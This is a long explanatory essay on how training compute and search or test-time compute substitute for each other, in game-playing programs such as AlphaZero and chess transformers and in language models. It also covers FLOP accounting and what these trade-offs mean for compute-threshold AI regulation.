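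More training resources don't always help. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) found that programs for checkers and the board game Oware improved with network size up to a point and then got worse. In both games, many lines of play converge on a small set of endings, so late positions come up unusually often in training. The larger networks evaluated these positions better but did worse on early positions, which matter more for the result of the game.

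In Connect Four, the same study found that the networks evaluate the most common positions most accurately. These are mainly early positions, which a conventional alpha-beta program takes the longest to solve because so many continuations follow. Training therefore works best where search would need the most computation. This qualifies the explanation that training has to improve play in all positions, since it improves some much more than others.

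### Strong chess without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how strong a chess program can become without searching. They took positions from 10 million online games and had Stockfish 16 evaluate every legal move in each position for 50 milliseconds, producing 15.3 billion evaluations. They then trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind modern language models, to predict Stockfish's evaluation of a move directly from the position. To play, the program rates each legal move and picks the highest-rated one.

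Memorization can't explain how well training replaces search, because most games soon reach positions that were not in the training data. The team's tournament included programs with and without search.

| Program | Search | Tournament rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | None | 1,777 |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations per move | 2,470 |
| LCZero | None | 2,292 |
| LCZero | 400 simulations per move | 2,858 |
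| Largest transformer | None | 2,299 |
| Stockfish 16, its teacher | 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2,711 |

The transformer would easily beat AlphaZero's network without search, but it would score only about 9 percent of the points against its teacher. Larger transformers did better, and Ruoss and colleagues leave open whether still larger ones would match the teacher.

The transformer reached a rating of 2,895 in blitz, a fast form of chess, against people on the website Lichess, which the team called grandmaster level. Its rating against other programs there was only 2,299. The team suggests that this may be partly because people resign lost games, whereas programs play on and may escape, and because programs punish occasional tactical mistakes more severely. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the word "grandmaster" for such networks because nobody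 has tested them at the slow time controls of classical chess. According to them, the only reported games against people outside online blitz are five against a player rated 2,100. A network from LCZero won all five, according to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026).

The transformer also got a little help from Stockfish's search. It stored no plans between moves, so in overwhelmingly won positions it sometimes switched between winning moves without finishing the game. When it gave each of its top five moves more than a 99 percent chance of winning and Stockfish agreed, the program played Stockfish's choice among them.

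Later networks play better and need much less computation. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a network on games in which LCZero had searched 600 nodes per move. The network picks a move after a single evaluation of the position and has a rating of 2,374, compared with 2,299 for the earlier transformer. It uses about 7.6 billion FLOPs per move, while the earlier one uses 427 billion because it has to rate every legal move separately. Both programs have a search depth of zero, even though the earlier one does 56 times as much arithmetic.

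Adding one ply of lookahead, in which the new network evaluates the position after each legal move, raises its rating by 92 points but takes about twenty times as much arithmetic. Search also remains useful with better training. When Monroe and colleagues put the network into the full LCZero engine, the engine gained more than 100 points over a version with an older network.

The new network can find quite deep combinations without search. Miłosz and colleagues tested it on positions with a forced checkmate. They counted a position as solved only if every move the network played kept the checkmate forced.

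| Forced mate in | Plies | Solved without search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 move | 1 | 99.9% |
| 2 moves | 3 | 98.8% |
| 3 moves | 5 | 92.6% |
| 4 moves | 7 | 77.2% |
| 5 moves | 9 | 58.0% |

A full search to nine plies would solve all of these positions, so the network has replaced much of that search but is less reliable. The network may also look ahead internally, since a depth of zero means only that no program outside it is building a search tree. Miłosz and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jenner and others that found evidence of this in one of LCZero's networks, whose calculation appears to take into account good moves several turns later.

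Miłosz and colleagues also trained the network further by letting it play itself without search. About two thousand training steps raised the share of mate-in-four puzzles it solved from 77 to 81 percent and its overall rating by at most 17 points. It had already given the right move a fair probability in the additional puzzles it solved. A version trained only on puzzles solved 96.8 percent of a large test set, up from 93.9, but lost about 260 rating points in ordinary play.

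### The optimization that a run-time budget misses

You can't tell from a search depth of zero how much search went into a program's training. All the Stockfish evaluations for Ruoss and colleagues would have taken a single processor about 8,864 days, or 24 years. That figure leaves out the earlier searches that went into Stockfish's own evaluation network.

Adding the searches done in training to the budget would still leave it incomplete, because training can optimize without search. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (Liu and Wang, 2026) presents QZero, a program that learned Go from scratch with no tree search in training, so its count of search simulations in training would be zero. Its network estimates the value of each move, and training adjusts each estimate toward the network's current estimate of the next position's value. After five months of training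 on seven graphics processors, QZero played at a level comparable to AlphaGo's.

Training compute includes this kind of learning, but adding it to test-time compute gives a misleading total. In the Hex example above, training took about 40 million times as much arithmetic as one move, so the total would hardly change if the program stopped searching, even though it would play worse. Dividing training compute among the moves doesn't work either, because each move's share would depend on how many games the program later plays.

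A run-time budget therefore fails the test of completeness, sometimes by a wide margin. In the position with two moves, a program that runs 10,000 simulations with the original network makes nearly the same choice as one that uses the trained network without search, yet measured by search budget, the first optimizes hard and the second doesn't optimize at all.

Optimization power can measure both programs, but only if the default is a policy from before the training, such as the original network's, rather than each program's current policy.

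## How much search can training replace in language models?

In Hex, a single exchange rate of about 15 described the trade-off between training and search fairly well. Nobody has found a single rate for language models. Estimates range from about 4 to 100, depending on how the model uses its extra test-time compute, how hard the questions are and whether the answers are easy to check.

### The first estimates

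In 2023, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson surveyed techniques for trading training compute against test-time compute without changing a model's performance. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* lists their results in orders of magnitude. The table shows the results for language models as factors.

| Technique | Largest factor in training compute | Largest factor in test-time compute | Average exchange rate |
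|---|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more text | 16 | 5 | 4 |
| Pruning (removing parameters that matter little) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Repeated sampling, answers expensive to check | 10 | 28 | 28 |
| Repeated sampling, answers cheap to check | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 |

(The last column assumes that the rate stays the same over the whole range.)

Villalobos and Atkinson's rule of thumb was that a technique can cut either training or inference compute by about a factor of ten if the other rises somewhat more than tenfold. Sampling can replace much more training when a proof checker or a test suite can easily reject wrong answers, because a weak model can then make a million attempts. When answers are hard to check, sampling can make up for only a tenfold reduction in training compute.

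Epoch AI worked out what such rates imply for a company's computing budget. Suppose a company uses 1 zettaFLOP (10²¹ FLOPs) to train a model and 100 to run it for all its users. At an exchange rate of 10, it could use 10 for each, for a total of 20 instead of 101. If the exchange rate is 10^α, the total is lowest when training gets α/(1 + α) of the compute. That share is half at a rate of 10 and two thirds at a rate of 100, so even a large error in the rate changes the best split only a little.

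### A small model against one 14 times larger

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared a version of Google's PaLM 2 given extra test-time compute with a model that had about 14 times as many parameters and answered each question once. The questions were 500 competition problems from MATH, which the researchers sorted into five difficulty levels by how often the smaller model solved each one in 2,048 attempts.

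The smaller model used its extra compute either to revise its answer several times or to search among partial solutions, with a reward model scoring each step. The team chose the settings that worked best for each level of difficulty.

To make the comparison fair, both models had to use the same total number of FLOPs. Training takes about 6 FLOPs per parameter for each token of training text. Generating a token takes about 2 per parameter, which the team doubled to cover the reward model. A model with M times the parameters, trained on the same text, therefore costs M times as much to train and M times as much to run. If the smaller model gets the whole difference at test time, its test-time compute can grow by a factor of

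M + (3/2) × (M − 1)/R

where R is the number of tokens the model will generate in use, divided by the number it saw in training. The team tried three values of R, for which the formula gives these budgets with M = 14:

| R | Increase in the smaller model's test-time compute |
|---|---|
| 0.08 | 258 times |
| 0.40 | 63 times |
| 11 | 16 times |

Training a model with less compute frees a fixed amount for inference. The more answers the model generates, the less of this compute is available for each one.

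The smaller model generally did better than the larger one on easy questions and at low values of R, but worse on hard questions and at high values. Its accuracy ranged from 27.8 percent above the larger model's to 52.9 percent below it, in relative terms, depending on the method, the difficulty and R. On the hardest fifth of the questions, no method of searching partial solutions made meaningful progress. Snell and colleagues concluded that pretraining compute and inference compute are not exchangeable one for one.

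Some of the team's choices favored the smaller model. They used the correct answers to sort the questions by difficulty, and they didn't count the compute used for the 2,048 attempts per question. They also enlarged the other model without training it on more text, which is probably not the best use of 14 times the training compute. The smaller model's losses on hard questions are therefore more convincing than its wins on easy ones.

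A simple calculation suggests why how much search training replaces depends so heavily on a question's difficulty, even for the same pair of models. With a perfect selector, a model that solves a question with probability p needs 1/p attempts on average. Suppose that more training raises p from 0.2 to 0.6 on an easy question and from 0.00001 to 0.001 on a hard one. The average number of attempts then falls from 5 to about 1.7 on the easy question, a factor of 3, and from 100,000 to 1,000 on the hard one, a factor of 100. If the better-trained model is also larger, each attempt takes more compute, so the saving in FLOPs is smaller.

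### Equal scores in public test results

PaLM 2 predates *reasoning models*, which developers train to write out long chains of thought before they answer. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) looked for the trade-off in public test results that include many reasoning models. The scores and token counts came from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and the training compute figures, many of them estimates, came from Epoch AI.

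Ruiloba Portilla grouped the results by training compute, in bands half an order of magnitude wide, and by the number of tokens the model wrote during the test. The score for each combination is the average of its ten best results. On a chart with training compute on one axis and tokens on the other, combinations with similar scores form rough L shapes. Near the corner of the L, a model can make up for less training with more tokens. Along the arms, more of one no longer makes up for a lack of the other.

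Ruiloba Portilla's headline result is that cutting training compute by one order of magnitude requires about 1.4 orders of magnitude more test-time compute, a factor of 25. The post's own figures give a lower rate. To score 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOPs needed 1.6 million tokens, and models trained with about 10²⁵ needed 111,300. That is a 14.4-fold difference, or 1.16 orders of magnitude. Both rates fall within the range of one to two orders of magnitude that Ruiloba Portilla takes from Villalobos and Atkinson.

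The factor of 14.4 is in tokens, so it can't be compared directly with the exchange rate of 15 in Hex, which is in FLOPs. A larger model uses more FLOPs for each token. If a developer splits a tenfold increase in training compute evenly between a larger model and more text, the model gets about 3.2 times as many parameters. The reduction in FLOPs is then a factor of 14.4/3.2, or about 4.5. The correction is smaller for models that use only some of their parameters for each token, as many recent ones do.

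The curves also compare different models rather than one model at several token budgets. The results with the most tokens come largely from newer models, which have better training methods as well as longer reasoning. Some of the apparent effect of additional tokens may therefore come from better training. Ruiloba Portilla names the scarcity of data as the main limitation, and it prevents a finer comparison that would separate the two effects.

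The plateaus are better established than the rate. In every half-year of releases that Ruiloba Portilla examined, average scores flattened as the number of tokens grew, and in most of them the result with the most tokens was not the best one. Scores have generally peaked at higher token counts over time, so newer models can benefit from larger budgets. The data cover only single runs of each test, and the plateau may lie elsewhere for repeated sampling.

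OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b allow a cleaner comparison, because OpenAI released them on the same day and both can reason with low or high effort. The larger model took about nine times as much compute to train. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, it gained 5.15 times as many points as the smaller one per tenfold increase in tokens. (The post calls this a gain per token, but its appendix shows the calculation uses tenfold increases.) On tau2-bench, which tests how well AI agents handle customer service, the smaller model gained more.

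Each of these gains comes from only two results, and a ratio like 5.15 can be large because the smaller model hardly improved. Still, the larger model's advantage tended to be greater on harder tests. This suggests that additional tokens replace training less effectively on hard tasks, because if the larger model gains more from them there, the smaller one needs even more tokens to catch up. Snell and colleagues' findings agree with this, but Ruiloba Portilla concludes from the same comparison that additional tokens replace training most effectively on hard, long tasks.

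### Choosing the model's size and the number of samples together

Both of these studies took the models as they were. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, asked how to train a model if one already knows that it will try each question many times. Their answer, the *Train-to-Test scaling laws*, extends a formula known as Chinchilla, after the DeepMind language model for which researchers developed it in 2022. Chinchilla predicts a model's *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from its number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D. Roberts and colleagues added a term for the number of samples k:

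loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

The other letters are constants that the team fitted to experiments. With several samples, the loss depends on the chance that at least one of them is correct. E is the part that remains however large N, D and k become. Each of the other terms shrinks as its own quantity grows, but the budgets don't allow all three to grow at once. Training takes 6ND FLOPs and drawing k samples takes 2Nk (counting one token per sample), so a larger model leaves room for less text and fewer samples. If C_train and C_test are the two budgets, using them up completely gives

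loss = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C_train)^β + G × (2N/C_test)^γ

A larger N now makes the second term smaller and the last two larger. The original Chinchilla formula has no last term, and its minimum is where the benefit of a slightly larger model balances the harm of slightly less training text. The new term adds a further penalty for size, so the minimum moves to a smaller model. Because D equals C_train/(6N), halving N doubles the training text and quadruples the number of tokens per parameter.

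The usual rule from Chinchilla is about 20 training tokens per parameter, and developers call a model *overtrained* if it was trained on many more. Roberts and colleagues fitted their formula to 106 small models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. They then compared overtrained models with conventional ones that used the same amount of compute in training and the same amount at test time. In one of their tests, LAMBADA, models must predict the last word of a passage.

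| | Conventional model | Overtrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 455 million | 37 million |
| Training tokens per parameter | 21 | 3,100 |
| Samples per question | 2 | 27 |
| Questions with at least one correct sample | 27.3% | 49.9% |

(The second and third rows follow from the budgets, which were 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs for training and 2 × 10⁹ per question.)

The best overtrained model also won on the other seven tests. Training compute and test-time compute therefore aren't enough to predict how well a system does, since two systems that match on both can differ in coverage by a factor of nearly two.

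Coverage favors the overtrained model here because it counts a success if any of the model's 27 guesses at the missing word is right. A user with no way to pick out the right guess might prefer the larger model's single best answer, so the advice to train small models for longer is most useful for tasks such as programming and formal proof, where answers can be checked automatically.

Overtrained models kept their advantage after further training on three of the tests, although the formula then gave a somewhat lower optimal amount of overtraining. All the experiments used models with fewer than a billion parameters, and the team's forecasts for training budgets up to 10²⁵ FLOPs are extrapolations. Developers already overtrain for another reason: small models are cheaper to run. Meta trained the smallest Llama 2 model on 2 trillion tokens, or about 290 per parameter.

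### Different kinds of training

In language models, as in Hex programs, training and search can replace each other smoothly within a limited range. In Hex, the range ends when the search tree has shrunk to a single position or when play is perfect, and in language models it ends when additional tokens or samples stop helping.

A stable exchange rate between training and search doesn't carry over to language models. A Hex program plays the same game at every budget, and the rules determine who has won. A language model may face an easy science question and then a long programming task, and a method for selecting among its answers that works for one may be useless for the other. The evidence from board games doesn't show that the rate is stable across tasks either, since Jones measured it on only one board size and the results from Go suggest a much lower rate.

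Developers first *pretrain* a language model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to make it better at reasoning. Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares reinforcement learning with test-time compute, using test results from OpenAI's reasoning models. Matching the gain from 100 times as much test-time compute typically took 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. At that exchange rate, 10 times as much reinforcement learning replaces only about 3 times as much test-time compute.

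Yet the first round of reinforcement learning can be far more effective than additional pretraining. Epoch AI and policy writers at Google DeepMind note that OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48 percent on GPQA Diamond, while o1-high, a reasoning model probably built on it, scored 77 percent. They think the reasoning training took less than a tenth of the compute used for pretraining. Part of the gain came from longer reasoning at test time, so the example doesn't measure the effect of training alone. Ord attributes such rapid gains to the very small amount of reinforcement learning that developers started with, which they could multiply many times over with little additional compute.

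Developers could also train a language model on the results of its own searches, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo Zero. Ord calls this *iterated distillation and amplification*, with long reasoning taking the place of tree search. If it worked as well as it did in Go, training could replace far more search than any of the rates above imply. When Ord discussed the idea in October 2025, no laboratory was known to have made it work for language models, and Ord thought it might stall after a few rounds.

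Ruiloba Portilla finds that conditions for such a cycle have improved. The cost of running a standard set of tests at a given level of performance fell by a median factor of 73 per year, although other ways of averaging the same data gave factors from 27 to 32,000. Cheaper answers make it easier to produce training data in bulk, but public data can't show whether developers are completing the cycle.

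When a language model learns from another model, its own training compute doesn't include the work that went into its teacher, as with the chess transformer that learned from Stockfish. DistilBERT, an early example cited by Epoch AI, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute.

### Rules based on training compute

Several governments have used training compute to decide which models need oversight. As of October 2025, the European Union's AI Act had extra requirements for models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOPs, and a California law used a threshold of 10²⁶. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of advanced AI, has proposed an international agreement that would ban training runs above 10²⁴.

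Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that such rules can miss capabilities that a model gains at run time. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOPs uses 10,000 times the normal test-time compute and performs like one trained with 10²⁷. An earlier version of the argument, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), uses a rule of thumb that counts each order of magnitude of test-time compute as 0.7 orders of magnitude of pretraining. Under that rule, the four extra orders of magnitude in Ord's example raise the exponent from 24 to 26.8, close to Ord's 27.

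Measured trade-offs give only limited support to an example this large. In Villalobos and Atkinson's survey, sampling made up for 1,000 times less training compute only when answers were easy to check, and it took a million times the test-time compute, rather than the example's 10,000. When answers were hard to check, sampling made up for at most a factor of ten. Ord acknowledges that current techniques often plateau, but notes that OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much compute in one test as the smaller o1-mini. These are different models, so the comparison doesn't show how far test-time compute can be scaled up with either one.

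Someone who wants to evade a threshold would need the trade-off between training and inference compute to work only on the tasks they care about. Ord points out that a user could run a few important tasks with 100,000 times the normal compute and the rest with the normal amount. The trade-off on dangerous tasks is therefore more relevant than an average over many tests.

In February 2025, Ord warned that scaling test-time compute "threatens to break this entire approach". By October, Ord no longer thought regulators necessarily had to abandon thresholds, because heavily trained models also benefit from test-time compute and will probably still include the most capable systems. Ruiloba Portilla's data support this, since models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens.

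That reply works if a threshold is meant to find the most capable models, but less well if it is meant to keep every model below some fixed level of danger, such as the ability to help build a weapon. A model under the threshold might reach that level through search, even if other models are far ahead of it.

Other defenders of thresholds propose a more limited role for them. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommend using them as a first filter that triggers notification and closer testing. The test results would then help determine which safeguards a developer needs. Epoch AI and its coauthors add that thresholds are practical because a developer knows before training begins roughly how much compute it will use, auditors can check the amount afterwards, and the figure is comparable between companies.

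In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) agree that rules for individual models remain useful but want additional rules for companies, cloud services and the systems built around the models. One of their examples is DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. That increase is small compared with Ord's factor of 10,000, and almost anyone can make an increase that small.

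Thresholds can also become outdated without any search at run time. In December 2026, *backslashN's Shortform* cited a statement by Anthropic that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train, counting reinforcement learning. A threshold at 10²⁶ would therefore miss most of a leading developer's recent models. Regulators could lower the threshold from time to time if better pretraining methods were the only cause, but Epoch AI and its coauthors doubt that this is enough when the whole training process keeps changing.

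OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that AI companies agree on limits based partly on loss after pretraining. Loss reflects what pretraining achieved, so unlike a count of FLOPs, it takes better methods into account. But as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, this loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. It also does not reflect any search done when people use the finished model.

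If the threshold included test-time compute, it would depend on how people use a model as well as on the model itself, and a developer can't know in advance how much compute each user will spend. Ord suggests setting a lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOPs, for models specially trained to reason at length, or testing for dangerous capabilities with a large test-time budget. Goemans and colleagues describe a similar shift in how developers test their models, from what a model can do to what someone with given resources could get it to do in a given time.

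## Can inference FLOPs put different kinds of search on one scale?

A rule covering run-time search would need a unit that works for every kind of search. Plies, simulations and samples each suit only some programs, but every program does arithmetic, so FLOPs seem a natural common unit. With 10¹⁵ FLOPs, the Hex program in the earlier example could choose about four million moves, and DeepMind's chess transformer about 2,300. A language model with 8 billion parameters could write about 62,500 tokens.

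These conversions leave out some of the work, however.

### Two FLOPs per parameter per token

The figure of 2 FLOPs per parameter that Snell and colleagues used for each generated token counts one multiplication and one addition, as Epoch AI explains. Only active parameters count, meaning those that the model uses for that token, so the usual estimate is

FLOPs ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens

If all 8 billion parameters are active, each token takes 16 billion FLOPs.

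The estimate leaves out *attention*, the step in which the model relates the current token to the earlier ones. The further the text has got, the more work this takes. Brown and colleagues include it with the approximation

FLOPs per token ≈ 2 × (parameters + 2 × layers × width × context length)

where the width is how many numbers represent each token inside the model, and the context length is how many tokens came before. The smaller Llama 3 model has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, so every earlier token adds about 524,000 FLOPs. After roughly 30,500 tokens, attention takes as much arithmetic as the parameters do.

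On average, half of a text precedes a token, so the total work of attention grows with the square of the text's length. Dividing the same number of tokens among N separate chains of reasoning reduces that work by a factor of N. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026), a study of competitive programming, reports that one step of reinforcement learning took four hours on 256 GPUs when answers averaged about 100,000 tokens. Because attention over such long texts takes so much compute, the team split its model's reasoning at test time across several independent threads, each made up of shorter texts.

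Many recent models use forms of attention that need less compute. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the larger V4 model needs only 27 percent as many FLOPs per token as its predecessor V3.2 when the context is a million tokens long, even though it has more active parameters. Epoch AI notes that Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5 use full attention in only a quarter of their layers, which cuts the computation that grows with the square of the context length to a quarter. So for long texts, a model with more parameters may do less arithmetic than one with fewer.

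A complete count of FLOPs would still omit the time a processor spends fetching data. For each new token, the processor has to load stored information about all the earlier ones, and modern chips calculate much faster than they load data. Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Kinetics*, convert this delay into "equivalent FLOPs" by counting the arithmetic that the chip could have done in the meantime. They estimate that attention accounts for 10 to 1,000 times as many equivalent FLOPs as the parameters once a chain exceeds 4,096 tokens.

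Small models need the most memory relative to their size. Qwen3-0.6B occupies 1.2 gigabytes, and the information it stores for 32,000 tokens takes up another 3.5 gigabytes. Qwen3-32B has over fifty times as many parameters but needs only 8 gigabytes to store the information for the same text.

The choice of measure can change which search looks more efficient. Sadhukhan and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of several sizes on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. Drawing many samples from a small model reached high coverage with the fewest FLOPs, but drawing fewer samples from a model with 14 billion parameters took fewer equivalent FLOPs.

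### Selectors, tools and experiments

The usual FLOP estimate counts writing the candidates but not choosing among them. A majority vote takes almost no arithmetic. But if a language model picks the best of 62 answers of 1,000 tokens each, it has to read 62,000 tokens, which takes about as many FLOPs as writing them. If all the answers are in one context, attention adds about as much again for a model with Llama's dimensions.

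An expensive way of choosing a program may be no better than a cheaper one. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had each of five inexpensive models write three programs for each of 100 problems, then compared two ways of choosing one program from the same three. Choosing by running the programs on the examples in the problem statement gave 453 correct submissions out of 500. Having the model judge its own programs gave 376, and leaving out this judgment would have saved 12 to 49 percent of the cost, depending on the model.

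Much of the difference came from cases where the judge returned no usable choice. Submitting the first program in those cases would have raised the judge's total to 437, still below that of the method that used less compute. In mathematics, where there were no examples to run, the judge did slightly better than a vote, with 186 of 292 answers correct compared with 182.

When a system uses tools, its inference FLOPs can leave out much more of the search. Suppose a language model with 8 billion parameters writes a 200-token command that runs Stockfish for an hour. Writing the command takes 3.2 trillion FLOPs, or 0.3 percent of a 10¹⁵-FLOP budget, while Stockfish may examine billions of positions. Adding Stockfish's FLOPs would not help much, because it mostly does integer arithmetic, which FLOPs don't count. An AI system that orders a laboratory experiment may rule out more hypotheses than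 it could by any amount of reasoning, but the experiment itself uses no FLOPs.

Outsiders can't make even the basic estimate of inference FLOPs for many commercial models, because the developers don't publish parameter counts. Brown and colleagues therefore compared some models by price. Five attempts per problem with DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 29.6 percent of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80, while one attempt per problem with GPT-4o solved 24 percent for $39. Prices also reflect profit margins and discounts, so FLOPs can't be calculated from them.

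### One budget, three searches

With 10¹⁵ FLOPs for one question, an 8-billion-parameter model could write a single chain of 62,500 tokens or 62 chains of 1,000 tokens each, and a 70-billion-parameter model could write 7 chains of 1,000 tokens each. The figures in the table are for models with the dimensions of the two Llama 3 models.

| | One long chain, 8 billion parameters | 62 short chains, 8 billion | 7 short chains, 70 billion |
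|---|---|---|---|
| FLOPs, usual estimate | 1.00 × 10¹⁵ | 0.99 × 10¹⁵ | 0.98 × 10¹⁵ |
| FLOPs with attention | 2.02 × 10¹⁵ | 1.01 × 10¹⁵ | 0.99 × 10¹⁵ |
| Tokens that can build on one another | 62,500 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| KL divergence with a perfect selector | 0 bits | 4.5 bits | 1.6 bits |

(The last row compares the selected answers with the answers that the same model gives after one chain of the same length, and assumes no ties.)

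The budgets are equal only under the usual estimate, which leaves out attention. With attention included, the long chain takes twice as much arithmetic as either of the others, and it would have to stop at about 38,400 tokens to stay within 10¹⁵ FLOPs.

Even with equal FLOPs, it isn't clear what "equal optimization" would mean. If it means an equal departure from the base policy, the last row shows that these searches aren't equal. The long chain scores zero because nothing selects among several chains, although the model may consider and reject many ideas while writing it. The 70-billion-parameter model gets fewer bits than the smaller one because it draws fewer samples, even though its base policy is probably much better.

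Another option is to use one default for all three, such as a single short chain from the smaller model, and compare how often each search succeeds. The comparison then depends on the question. Here are three invented questions with the chance that at least one chain reaches the right answer, and each chain's success rate in brackets.

| Question | One long chain, 8 billion | 62 short chains, 8 billion | 7 short chains, 70 billion |
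|---|---|---|---|
| A puzzle that needs a lucky first idea | 60% (60%) | 96% (5%) | 92% (30%) |
| An obscure fact | 1% (1%) | 6% (0.1%) | 92% (30%) |
| A calculation with thousands of steps | 60% (60%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) |

Each search does best on one of the questions. A correct answer to the puzzle is worth 4.3 bits whichever search finds it, so at equal FLOPs the searches differ in how often they find it. The formula gives no finite number for the long calculation because the default never succeeds.

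In real data, Brown and colleagues found a similar dependence on the task. When they gave the two Llama 3 models equal FLOPs, the smaller one always had higher coverage on GSM8K, MATH and MiniF2F-MATH, while the larger one almost always did better on CodeContests. They say FLOPs may be a crude measure of cost, partly because hardware can process many samples of the same question together more efficiently than a single sample.

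### A long chain worth exponentially many short ones

On some problems, no realistic number of short chains can replace a long one. Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, study networks of points joined by links. The model receives a shuffled list of the links, a starting point and two possible destinations, and must say which destination is connected to the start. Exactly one is, so guessing is right half the time.

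In networks called *bridge graphs*, the route passes through a series of junctions. Two paths lead from each junction to the next. They look the same at the start, but one is twice as long as the other. A separate, identical copy of the network contains the wrong destination. The searcher begins at the starting point and can only look up which points are linked to one it has already found.

Suppose there are 20 junctions and each short road takes 100 steps, so the shortest route takes 2,000. A searcher limited to 2,000 steps has to choose the short road every time. Its chance of doing so is at most one in two at each junction, so its chance of reaching the destination is at most one in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. With 6,000 steps it always succeeds, because each junction has at most three unexplored roads and it can follow every one for 100 steps. It would take at least 727,000 searches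 of 2,000 steps each, or about 1.45 billion steps in total, to have an even chance that at least one succeeds.

The theorem also covers searches that are somewhat longer than the shortest route. Reaching the next junction takes at least 100 steps half the time and at least 200 the other half, so the average is at least 150. A searcher with clearly fewer than 150 steps per junction needs above-average luck over the whole route, and the chance of that falls exponentially with the number of junctions. Searches that run out of steps can only guess, so they vote equally often for each destination. The few successful ones hardly affect the vote unless there are exponentially many searches. But a single search with somewhat more than 200 steps per junction almost always succeeds if there are many junctions.

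This proof applies to an abstract searcher, not to language models. Mirtaheri and colleagues give reasons to think a transformer is similarly limited, since it can follow only a few links for each token it writes, but they have not proved it.

The result proved for transformers themselves is weaker. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so a chain of ten tokens allows only a fixed number of successive operations, however large the network being searched is. A majority vote among chains adds one more operation. Computer scientists widely believe, but have not proved, that circuits of this kind can't determine in general which points are connected. If so, voting among such chains does essentially no better than guessing on some large networks, even if the number of chains grows as any fixed power of the network's size. A single chain can explore the whole network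 if its length grows as a fixed power of the network's size.

### Testing the theorem on language models

Mirtaheri and colleagues trained small transformers on bridge graphs with up to five junctions. They trained some on examples that showed only the shortest route and others on examples of *depth-first search*, which follows one path until it ends and then goes back to try another. With five junctions, the models trained on searches always found a valid route, while those trained on shortest routes never did.

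At the junctions, the models trained on shortest routes did about as well as someone who picks a road at random. With d junctions, the chance of following the shortest route in this way is

1 / (3 × 4^(d−1))

which is 1 in 768 for five junctions. (These graphs also had dead ends, so there were more wrong roads than in the theorem.) At that rate, it takes about 2,300 chains to have a 95 percent chance that one succeeds, and each additional junction multiplies the number by four. In tests with three junctions, accuracy rose with the number of chains about as this calculation predicts.

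The team saw the same pattern in three existing reasoning models with 32 billion parameters, using graphs with only two junctions. The models needed about a thousand tokens before they did noticeably better than guessing, partly because they first described how they would approach the problem. Even a vote among 64 shorter chains helped little. In the budget example, each of the 62 chains of 1,000 tokens would end at about the point where these models started to do better than guessing.

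Once chains are long enough to solve a problem fairly often, lengthening them further helps less and less, and Mirtaheri and colleagues conclude that sampling more chains can then be a better use of tokens. Long chains also have no special advantage when the steps don't depend on one another. Trying 62 combinations on a lock takes 62 attempts, whether one person makes them all or 62 people make one each.

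### Carrying out long tasks

Graph problems require a model to find a route, but long chains of reasoning can also matter when the model already knows what to do. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of common words, each with a number, and asked them to add up the numbers for some of those words. Without writing out their reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably handle more than six words at once. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on V3, handled more than 100, and GPT-5 handled 2,176.

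The team then tested whether voting could replace written reasoning. At each turn, the model Gemma 3 12B received two words and gave enough direct answers to use as many tokens as one answer with reasoning. The majority vote was only slightly more accurate than a single direct answer and far less accurate than the answer with reasoning.

Sinha and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. A transformer could in principle add a list of numbers without intermediate steps, so future models may learn to do so. The team therefore also compared direct answers with written reasoning on matrix multiplication, because experts believe that multiplying a long sequence of matrices requires successive steps. Without written reasoning, the models failed to multiply even two small matrices.

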